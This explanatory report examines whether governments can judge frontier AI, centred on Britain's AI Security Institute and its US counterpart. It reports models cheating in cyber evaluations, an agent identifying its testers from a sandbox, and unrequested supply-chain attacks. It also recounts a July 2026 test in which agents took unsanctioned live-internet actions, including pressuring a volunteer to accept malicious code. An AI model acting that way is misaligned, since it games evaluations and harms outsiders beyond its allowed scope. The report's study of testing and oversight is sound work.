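# Can AI Developers and Governments Cooperate on Safety When Governments Understand Little of the Technology?

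## What governments knew about advanced AI in the early 2020s

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known developers, the companies that train these models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and changes the numbers until the network predicts that data well. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so even the developer learns what a new model can do largely by trying it. Structured tests of a model are called evaluations. Some measure ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure how well a model's safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them.

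Most people first encountered this kind of model in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Governments had already written about AI. The White House issued orders on American leadership in AI in 2019 and on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in 2020, and Britain adopted a National AI Strategy in 2021. These documents dealt mostly with research, investment and the use of AI in public offices. They gave officials little help in deciding how dangerous a particular model was, or whether its developer should release it.

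AI developers know much more about their systems than the governments dealing with them, a gap called information asymmetry. Cooperation on safety has to work despite this gap. A developer might share its test results, let outsiders examine a model before release, or hold a release back because of what officials found. Optimists expect governments to learn enough from these contacts to become useful partners, while sceptics expect them to stay dependent on developers. Both views start from some estimate of what governments knew between about 2020 and 2024, and several research groups measured parts of that knowledge.

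### Information, staff, authority and speed

To act on the safety of a frontier model, a government needs information about the model, staff who can interpret that information, legal authority, and enough speed to act before newer models replace it. The information and the ability to interpret it make up the government's understanding of the technology. Legal authority is separate from understanding, and an agency may have one without the other. An agency with sweeping powers over releases, for example, may have nobody who can tell a good safety test from a bad one.

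A regulator can have authority over a technology without understanding it well enough, as happened in American aviation. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) describes the groundings of the Boeing 737. The Federal Aviation Administration had authority over the aircraft, but its engineers did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. The software was treated as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so ignorance alone does not explain the failure.

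### Where the experts and the computers were

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, gave an early warning about staffing in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Technical Talent in Government*, the commissioners described an "alarming talent deficit" in the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and called it the greatest impediment to the country's being ready for AI by 2025. Low salaries, cumbersome hiring and slow security clearances contributed, but the commissioners thought a bigger obstacle was that technical people believed, often rightly, that a government job would not let them do meaningful work with modern tools.

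The commissioners also warned that an agency that relies solely on contractors for digital expertise loses the ability to judge what the contractors are selling. They did not believe that the government could end its shortage of experts by recruiting, because the United States had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 and its universities produced about 71,000 new computer scientists a year. They therefore wanted a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year, and a degree-granting academy for digital public service. The commissioners were writing about national security work in general and did not examine whether anyone in government could judge a frontier model, but their warning about contractors also applies to a government that relies on a developer's own evaluations.

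*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, puts more of the blame on pay. Federal pay scales top out around $250,000, which the institute calls a fraction of what industry offers even the median AI specialist. The disagreement matters because an ordinary ministry will lose experts almost every time if pay decides where they work, but a small, well-equipped testing body could hire good people below market rates if interesting work decides. Britain set up a testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023.

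*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites an estimate that less than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, compared with 60% into industry and 24% into academia. Reuel and colleagues cite an older American survey in which government's share was below 1%.

AI research had been shifting towards industry for years. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, introduces a 2023 article in *Science* in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson trace the shift. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. The rate at which companies hired AI professors away from universities rose eightfold after 2006. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. US agencies outside defence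 allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates industry's advantage, since it sets one country's civilian agencies against companies worldwide. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out.

A government without its own experts would normally ask professors for advice. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) estimated that companies had more than a thousand times as much computing power as universities, and stated that no university could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. Professors who can neither build the largest models nor look inside them have to base their advice on whatever developers choose to release.

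### What officials did with the duties they had

Hiring figures are only indirect evidence of how a government performs. Lawrence and colleagues examined performance directly by breaking three binding American measures (the orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020) into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had implemented each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements, and for 26 of the 45 they could not determine whether agencies had implemented them.

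One of these duties required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan listing the laws under which they could regulate AI, the AI-related information they collected from the companies they oversaw, and any rules they were considering. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that the duty probably covered. Eighteen months after the deadline, five had published a plan. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and more than 32 active collections of information. The researchers found no plan from the Departments of Transportation, Homeland Security or Commerce, which later housed the federal AI testing centre. So in late 2022 most of these agencies had not told the public what powers they had over AI, and some may not have worked this out themselves.

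The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline. The government was also short of AI experts and had no official estimate of the shortage. The federal personnel office had until July 2022 to estimate how many AI specialists each agency needed, but Lawrence and colleagues found that it had not done so.

The study may have missed work that agencies never published, and most of the 45 requirements dealt with the government's own research and use of AI, not frontier models. Yet these were fairly simple legal duties, several with fixed deadlines, and an administration that misses them will probably struggle with harder ones. The contrast between Energy and Health also suggests that an average hides large differences between agencies, and that one agency can be competent while many others are weak.

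Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covers newer duties, such as appointing a chief AI officer in each agency, and describes the earlier record as weak and inconsistent. Publicly reported uses of AI rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to over 3,600 across 41 agencies, according to the Digital Government Hub's (2026) summary of Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Brookings also found large differences between agencies. Using AI makes agencies more familiar with it, but does not give them the ability to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

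The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found a similar shortage in Britain. Of the 87 government bodies that answered its survey, 70% named difficulty in recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills as a barrier to using AI. By October 2022, government had more than 4,000 vacancies in digital, data and technology jobs, and contractors, agency workers and temporary staff made up about a third of its digital professionals. Only 30% of the surveyed bodies had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. The study did not cover the regulation of AI in the wider economy, so its figures do not directly measure regulators' expertise, but they do describe the workforce from which a British regulator would have to recruit.

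Many local elected officials in the United States felt that they knew too little about AI to make decisions about it, even as their support for regulating it grew. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of county, municipal and township officials, one in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT (524 responses) and one in 2023 after it (504 responses). Across both surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI (54% by another count in the same paper), and 30% felt adequately informed. Between the surveys, support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

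Hatz and colleagues asked officials how informed they felt, not how much they knew, and surveyed different people each year. Most respondents (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI soon. The results may not hold for state legislators or for Congress, which closed its technology-assessment office in 1995.

### Laws and their timing

Governments had little legal authority over AI in these years, and legislators were slow to create more. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023 without passing a comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023 and enacted 14, many of them on single topics such as police use of AI or faked images in political advertising. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required companies to report on the training and testing of certain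 powerful models. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and member states gave their final approval in May 2024. ChatGPT, which became the best-known AI product in the world, appeared about halfway between those dates, so legislators had to fit it into a bill the Commission had drafted before its release.

### The proposal to measure, and the missing tools

Before ChatGPT's release, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed a remedy in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They urged governments to measure AI systems themselves. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They pointed out that governments measure inflation and road traffic and use the results to manage both. For AI, officials convened experts from time to time, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too haphazard and too slow.

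Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a definite question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement over time so that officials could notice change. Their example was face recognition. In 2018 an academic project named Gender Shades showed that commercial systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published an evaluation of more than a hundred such systems, with some 1,200 pages of supporting technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results instead of occasional audits. They also wanted governments to keep the core of the work in-house, partly to train officials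 who could then advise their colleagues on other fast-moving technologies.

NIST's testing of face recognition is the best evidence from the period that a public body can test commercial AI in depth. But face recognition was a narrow technology, and an evaluator could score it by counting errors. A frontier model answers almost any request, and nobody has a full list of what to check.

The proposal also limited governments' access to AI systems, and this limit matters more now than it did in 2021. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to company information. Governments would examine what an ordinary customer could see. Customers do not see a frontier model until it is released, so pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before release, requires more access than the proposal asked for.

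They predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would deploy AI with harmful side effects and officials would have no tools to respond. The information gap would widen until a release surprised policymakers and pushed them into hurried, badly informed lawmaking. Private companies would fund their own measurement schemes, driven by narrow commercial interests. Events since 2023 allow a fairly direct check of these predictions.

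Even a government that hires the staff and passes the law may lack the tools to enforce it. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of technical research, and found that many rules required tools that researchers had barely developed or had not developed at all. For example, under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations), and the developer must then notify the European Commission. But outsiders had no way to verify that a large training run was under way. Researchers had proposed chips that would report or limit their own calculations, but until something like that exists, enforcement starts with the developer's own notice.

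The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and Biden's order called for the results of adversarial tests. But Reuel and colleagues found that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risks. Researchers often doubted that existing evaluations measured what they were meant to. Officials in Washington also hoped to detect AI-generated images and text, but detection remained unreliable for content without a built-in watermark.

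This finding casts doubt on how much developers knew, as well as on governments' competence. Developers ran the same immature evaluations. They had large advantages, including the model, the records of its training and far more money, but they had no settled science of AI risk to withhold from governments. Both sides were guessing on the hardest questions, although developers were better placed to guess.

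The shortage of tools and people can also shape the rules. Laws on AI usually leave the technical detail to standards, and standards bodies depend mainly on contributions from the industry concerned. Reuel and colleagues see a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because industry experts would be writing their own employers' obligations. Independent auditors could counter this influence, but few organisations were able to do such work in 2024.

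### The sceptic's argument

Taken together, these findings support a sceptical argument that runs as follows.

1. Officials cannot judge frontier models for themselves.
2. Most of the people who can judge them work for developers.
3. Governments therefore know about frontier models only what developers tell them.
4. Public institutions learn more slowly than the models change.
5. Cooperation on safety therefore happens on the developers' terms, or it happens too late.

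The evidence is strongest on where the experts work. Both estimates of government's share of new PhDs, though rough, are below 2%. The evidence that officials could not judge frontier models is weaker. The surveys and audits measured general AI skills, self-reported confidence and the completion of paperwork, and none tested how well officials could assess a frontier model. Reuel and colleagues noted that there was little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were.

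The most doubtful part of the sceptic's argument seems to be the inference that governments are ignorant because few experts work for them. A small fraction of the field might be enough to staff a testing body, which needs a certain number of specialists rather than a particular share of each year's graduates. Governments can also learn without a developer's goodwill. A legislature can require reports and protect employees who come forward, and an accident may become public even if the developer wants it kept secret. The sceptic is right only if these channels fail or developers control them. Control is quite plausible where testing is voluntary, because the developer then decides which version of a model the testers see, how long they have with it and what they learn about its training. A sensible check on any instance of cooperation is therefore whether the government could have obtained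 the same information against the developer's wishes.

A government might understand frontier models very well and still have no legal power over them. Cooperation would then still happen on the developers' terms. Sceptics of cooperation could therefore be right even if they are wrong that governments understand little of the technology, and in that case educating officials better would not solve the problem.

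Delays of 16 months for a memorandum and about three years for the AI Act give decent support to the claim that institutions are slow. But these were delays in writing guidance and law, and a single office may learn much faster than the government around it.

### What would count as "in time"

Whether governments can learn in time depends on how fast the models improve. A common measure is the length of task an AI system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months. AISI gave one in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter success rate of 80%,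 and Anthropic gave another in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

At four months per doubling, task length grows eightfold in a year. A delay of 16 months, like the one over the White House guidance, would span four doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks. The pace was slower when that delay occurred, and METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is more than six months. The measure also has weaknesses. It requires models to succeed only half the time, which is far from dependable, and the tasks come mostly from software. METR regards results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the strongest models had reached that length by the spring of 2026. The trend also does not show when any particular danger will appear.

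Expert forecasts do not supply a date either. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. The corresponding estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026 was October 2032. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Clark, who co-wrote the measurement proposal, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. These forecasters were answering different questions, which explains some of the spread. Even so, legislatures have no agreed deadline to plan around.

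It may be better to define "in time" by capability than by date. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to recognise when restraint is necessary before anyone builds either a directly catastrophic system or one that can automate AI research. To do this, governments need enough information to anticipate those capabilities. *The Closing Window* therefore favours mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers. Without this information, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Some uncertainty would remain even with reporting, because the standard tests often miss important capabilities and officials can only pass on warnings that tests have produced.

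## Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the developer releases them. When Britain founded it in 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher. AISI now has more than a hundred technical staff, but it has no legal power over developers. It is therefore a test of whether a government can learn to judge frontier models, and of how useful that ability is when developers can refuse to cooperate.

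### Hiring the experts

AISI began as a taskforce, for which ministers had announced £100 million (UK Parliament, 2023). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023. According to its first progress report that September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the department initially had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. A month before Hogarth arrived, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark and replied that if it were true, society could not cope with the pace of AI.

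Within 11 weeks the Taskforce had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit research groups, with a combined 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director, which gave the researchers a manager who knew how Whitehall worked. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary.

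The Taskforce also relied on partners for skills it lacked. The first included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and Trail of Bits, a security company. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations and 150 years of combined experience. Combined years are a crude measure of competence, and headcount is easier to interpret. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It was called the AI Safety Institute from November 2023 to February 2025.

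Hogarth's account of recruitment bears on the American disagreement over whether pay or interesting work decides where experts go. Computer Weekly quoted the Taskforce's second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The first report mentioned no exemption from government pay rules, and the Taskforce's spending came under the same Treasury controls as the rest of its department. The Taskforce's early growth suggests that interesting work can outweigh pay, at least for a small office with the Prime Minister's backing and a world summit on AI safety a few weeks away, advantages that few ministries can offer recruits.

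In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a governance team at OpenAI and also advised the Prime Minister on AI. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate, though the Treasury may spread it over a longer period.

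Several of AISI's leaders once worked for companies whose models it tests. Former employees know where a developer's own tests are likely to be weak, but they may also share its assumptions or hope to return. The Taskforce applied the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs after government service. Such rules can deal with a shareholding or a job offer but do little about shared assumptions, so a government that wants people who have built frontier models will have to accept some of this risk.

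### How a pre-deployment test works

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the stages of a test. Some of what it describes was established practice at the time, and some was still planned.

In its first year, AISI chose to test models likely to match or surpass the strongest existing ones, judging this roughly by the amount of computing power used to train them. It acknowledged that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

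Staff then prepare as much as they can before the model arrives, because the developer may be close to releasing it. They write the test questions, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and research directors and outside advisers review these in advance. Fixing the method early also makes it harder to adjust the test to suit the result. AISI gives each main developer and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and restricts the details to people who need them.

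The next stage depends on the developer. A commercial chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, partly because of its training and partly because of filters around it. A tester who sees only that version cannot tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. AISI therefore asks for both the version planned for release and a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests that the commercial version would refuse. It also wants to be able to switch off the filters and fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). The developer's staff can help by explaining how to get the best performance from the model and sharing their own test results. AISI also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, since the logs would reveal the questions.

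With this access, testers look at four areas. They measure how much a model could help someone misuse chemistry, biology or hacking, and how it affects people and society, for instance by manipulating their beliefs. They also check whether it can carry out long sequences of actions without supervision, and how well its safeguards resist attack. The methods differ greatly in cost:

- **Automated questions.** The model answers questions in a field such as chemistry, and a second AI system grades the answers against a marking guide that experts wrote. AISI checks these grades against human ones.
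- **Agent tasks.** Testers connect the model to software tools and set it a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of data in a practice computer system.
- **Expert red teaming.** Specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help from it or to break its safeguards.
- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

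AISI planned to use the cheap methods first and the expensive ones only where the results gave cause for concern.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2 | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks |

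AISI recognised that if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the deeper tests that might have found it. Time is also limited, because the developer sets the release date and a worrying first result can add several weeks of work. AISI was considering running most of its tests on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the two models were similar enough for the results to apply to the new one.

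AISI also said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the full extent of a model's abilities. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, while one that fails may only have needed better tools or instructions. AISI reported in 2026 that just raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use during a test changed the agent's measured ability.

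Testers report to the developer before release so it can repair its safeguards, but they do not reveal their full methods. Other parts of government also learn of the findings, while the public sees only what AISI chooses to publish. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists national security partners and foreign counterparts among AISI's contacts and describes the findings as informing policy.

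AISI does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that. It also cannot order a developer to hand over a model, wait for the tests to finish or cancel a release.

### The access dispute of 2024

In September 2023 the Taskforce reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the government "deep model access". At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading companies and governments agreed that testing was important. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Two months later Politico found that several developers had not given it access to their models before release. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could have tested some models early while other developers withheld theirs. But the promise had meant less than many people assumed, and the government had no legal power to enforce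 it.

Developers can have good reasons for limiting access. An unreleased model is a valuable secret, and a version without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands. In a project supported by Google, the British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) sets out the threats that outside access creates and the controls that might contain them. A developer racing its competitors also has a more self-interested reason to limit access, since testing can delay a launch.

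AISI's access improved without a new law. By October 2024 it had completed several pre-deployment tests, and before the end of the year it published joint evaluations with its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI tools unavailable to the public and details of their safeguards. That November AISI published results from a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. By July 2026 its work extended well beyond finished products, and its staff were running test attacks on the monitoring systems that developers use internally to watch their AI agents.

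AISI's skills probably helped bring this about. A developer gains little from showing its model to officials who cannot interpret it, but it may gain a good deal from testers who find holes in its safeguards for free. AISI also had national security expertise that developers could not easily get elsewhere. Public embarrassment over the Politico story may also have contributed, and there is no good way to tell how much each cause mattered.

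The improvement may also vary between developers. The organisational announcements the AI Security Institute (AISI) published up to October 2026 include no partnership with Meta or xAI comparable to those with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI may still have access to Meta's and xAI's models, but outsiders cannot assume that every developer treats it the same way.

### What AISI's tests have found

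The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. This record is one of the institute's main strengths, because a series of scores on the same kind of task can show a minister how fast an ability is growing, which a single score cannot. In September 2026, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that frontier models were reliably finishing longer and longer cyber tasks. Since late 2024 the length had been doubling every five months, and the newest models were well above this trend. Whittlestone and Clark had asked for roughly this kind of tracking in 2021.

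AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is the best-known example of its work. Its staff had built simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must carry out a long attack from beginning to end, and by March 2026 they had tested seven models on two of them. This let them compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models when they tested it that spring. It completed all 32 steps of one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of these simulations.

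The apparent doubling in the success rate could be due to chance. With ten attempts in each round, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time even if the true rate were unchanged. It matters more that a model could finish at all. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with staff who notice and respond. Still, AISI had a suitable test ready before the ability appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that public institutions always learn too late.

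AISI can do some of this work without a developer's permission. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This information, which no American developer could have withheld, helps a government judge how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

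AISI depends on the goodwill of its partners, but it has published results that were awkward for them. In February 2026 it described an automated method of getting past the strongest safeguards then in use. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. These publications are evidence that AISI has not been captured by the companies it tests, although outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish. The Astra results appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun to roll out the model, which was too late for customers who wanted to see them before they started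 using it.

AISI's researchers have also looked for faults in their own methods. In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in all of their cyber evaluations. When a model reaches the right answer by an unintended route, its score doesn't measure the skill being tested, and someone has to read the record of its actions to detect this. In April they had placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and found that it could name AISI and identify one of the human operators.

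### The July 2026 test

Government testing can cause an accident. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been comparing an older simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Investigators found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

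In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that, in several cases, human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one of these actions, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. These rates do not reliably predict how either model behaves elsewhere. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it often does to measure a model's full ability.

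AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. In some runs the instructions mistakenly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity up to three days after it began. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

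This last admission gives reason to doubt that expert officials can keep pace with AI. AISI's staff had themselves measured the rapid growth in models' cyber abilities, yet they still used a precaution designed for weaker models. A testing body with access to models without safeguards is also more dangerous than an ordinary user if its own controls fail.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm, informed GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and published an account that acknowledged its own errors. It promised tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, and planned an outside review by METR. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do, and later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The case for public testing still holds after the incident, partly because a developer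 testing the same models would face the same hazard. But a testing body needs security engineers as well as AI researchers, and outsiders should check its precautions.

### Expertise without legal power

Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety. In an update on 7 September 2026, Narayan discussed the summer's incidents but listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

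The government's tone then changed more than its legislative programme did. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the proposed measures were narrower. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

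On 18 November a second parliamentary committee took up the question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but identifies ten gaps around it, including the lack of any legal right of access to models, duty to report incidents or power to stop a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a developer and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

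The Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough. That day he told a parliamentary committee that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an account of the session, mentions the cyber bill but no frontier AI bill. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the arrangement remained voluntary at the start of December.

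AISI had briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter, which he asked it to publish. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he could compare the companies' account with the judgement of people who had tested the models. A prime minister in early 2023 would have had almost nobody in the department to check that account. The government made this real gain in understanding in a little over three years.

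The objection that AISI lacks power is still strong. Without a developer's cooperation, AISI can test open-weight models and whatever an ordinary customer can use, but it cannot see a closed model before release, obtain a helpful-only version or have the filters switched off. A developer can therefore withhold the information most useful for preventing harm. Access has widened since 2024, but a developer could narrow it again, and would have the most reason to do so if AISI were about to find something that threatened a major launch.

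A law could require developers to give AISI their models and enough time to test them, but it could not easily make their engineers talk candidly about the models' weaknesses. The committee proposed separating the regulator from AISI, which might preserve these conversations, but developers might still hold back because they would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator. A power to stop releases is also hard to use without agreement on how much risk is unacceptable. AISI began work on such thresholds in 2024, but two years later the committee listed their absence as the first of the ten gaps it identified.

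Geography also limits what Parliament can do. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the strongest models are based in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer might respond by launching later in Britain. The condition also would not cover a model that a company used only internally abroad. Britain would have more influence if the United States imposed similar requirements, or if the two governments tested models together.

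The cyber bill comes closest to creating a new source of compulsory information. It would require data centres, managed IT companies and providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If ministers extended its reporting rules to AI incidents, the government would learn about some failures even when developers didn't want to disclose them, but only after they happened. AISI would still need developers' agreement to test new models.

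## The US government's AI testing centre

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce laboratory that tested face recognition. The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence and does not indicate how capable a system is.

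Like AISI, CAISI tests frontier models before release but cannot block their release. It hired respected researchers and reached agreements with five developers, but in 2026 it lost two directors within three months, and the White House halted most of its public reports. Its history is therefore a test of whether a government can keep the expertise it acquires.

### A changing mission

Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the institute its first tasks, such as developing standards for the safety and security of AI systems. NIST formally established it in February 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports the appointments made that April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave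 as intended. The institute also had a consortium of more than 200 members, including companies, universities, unions and non-profits.

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) notes. This ended the requirement that developers report to the government. The institute survived but relied more on what developers chose to show it.

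Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI would also make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and represent American interests against what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation.

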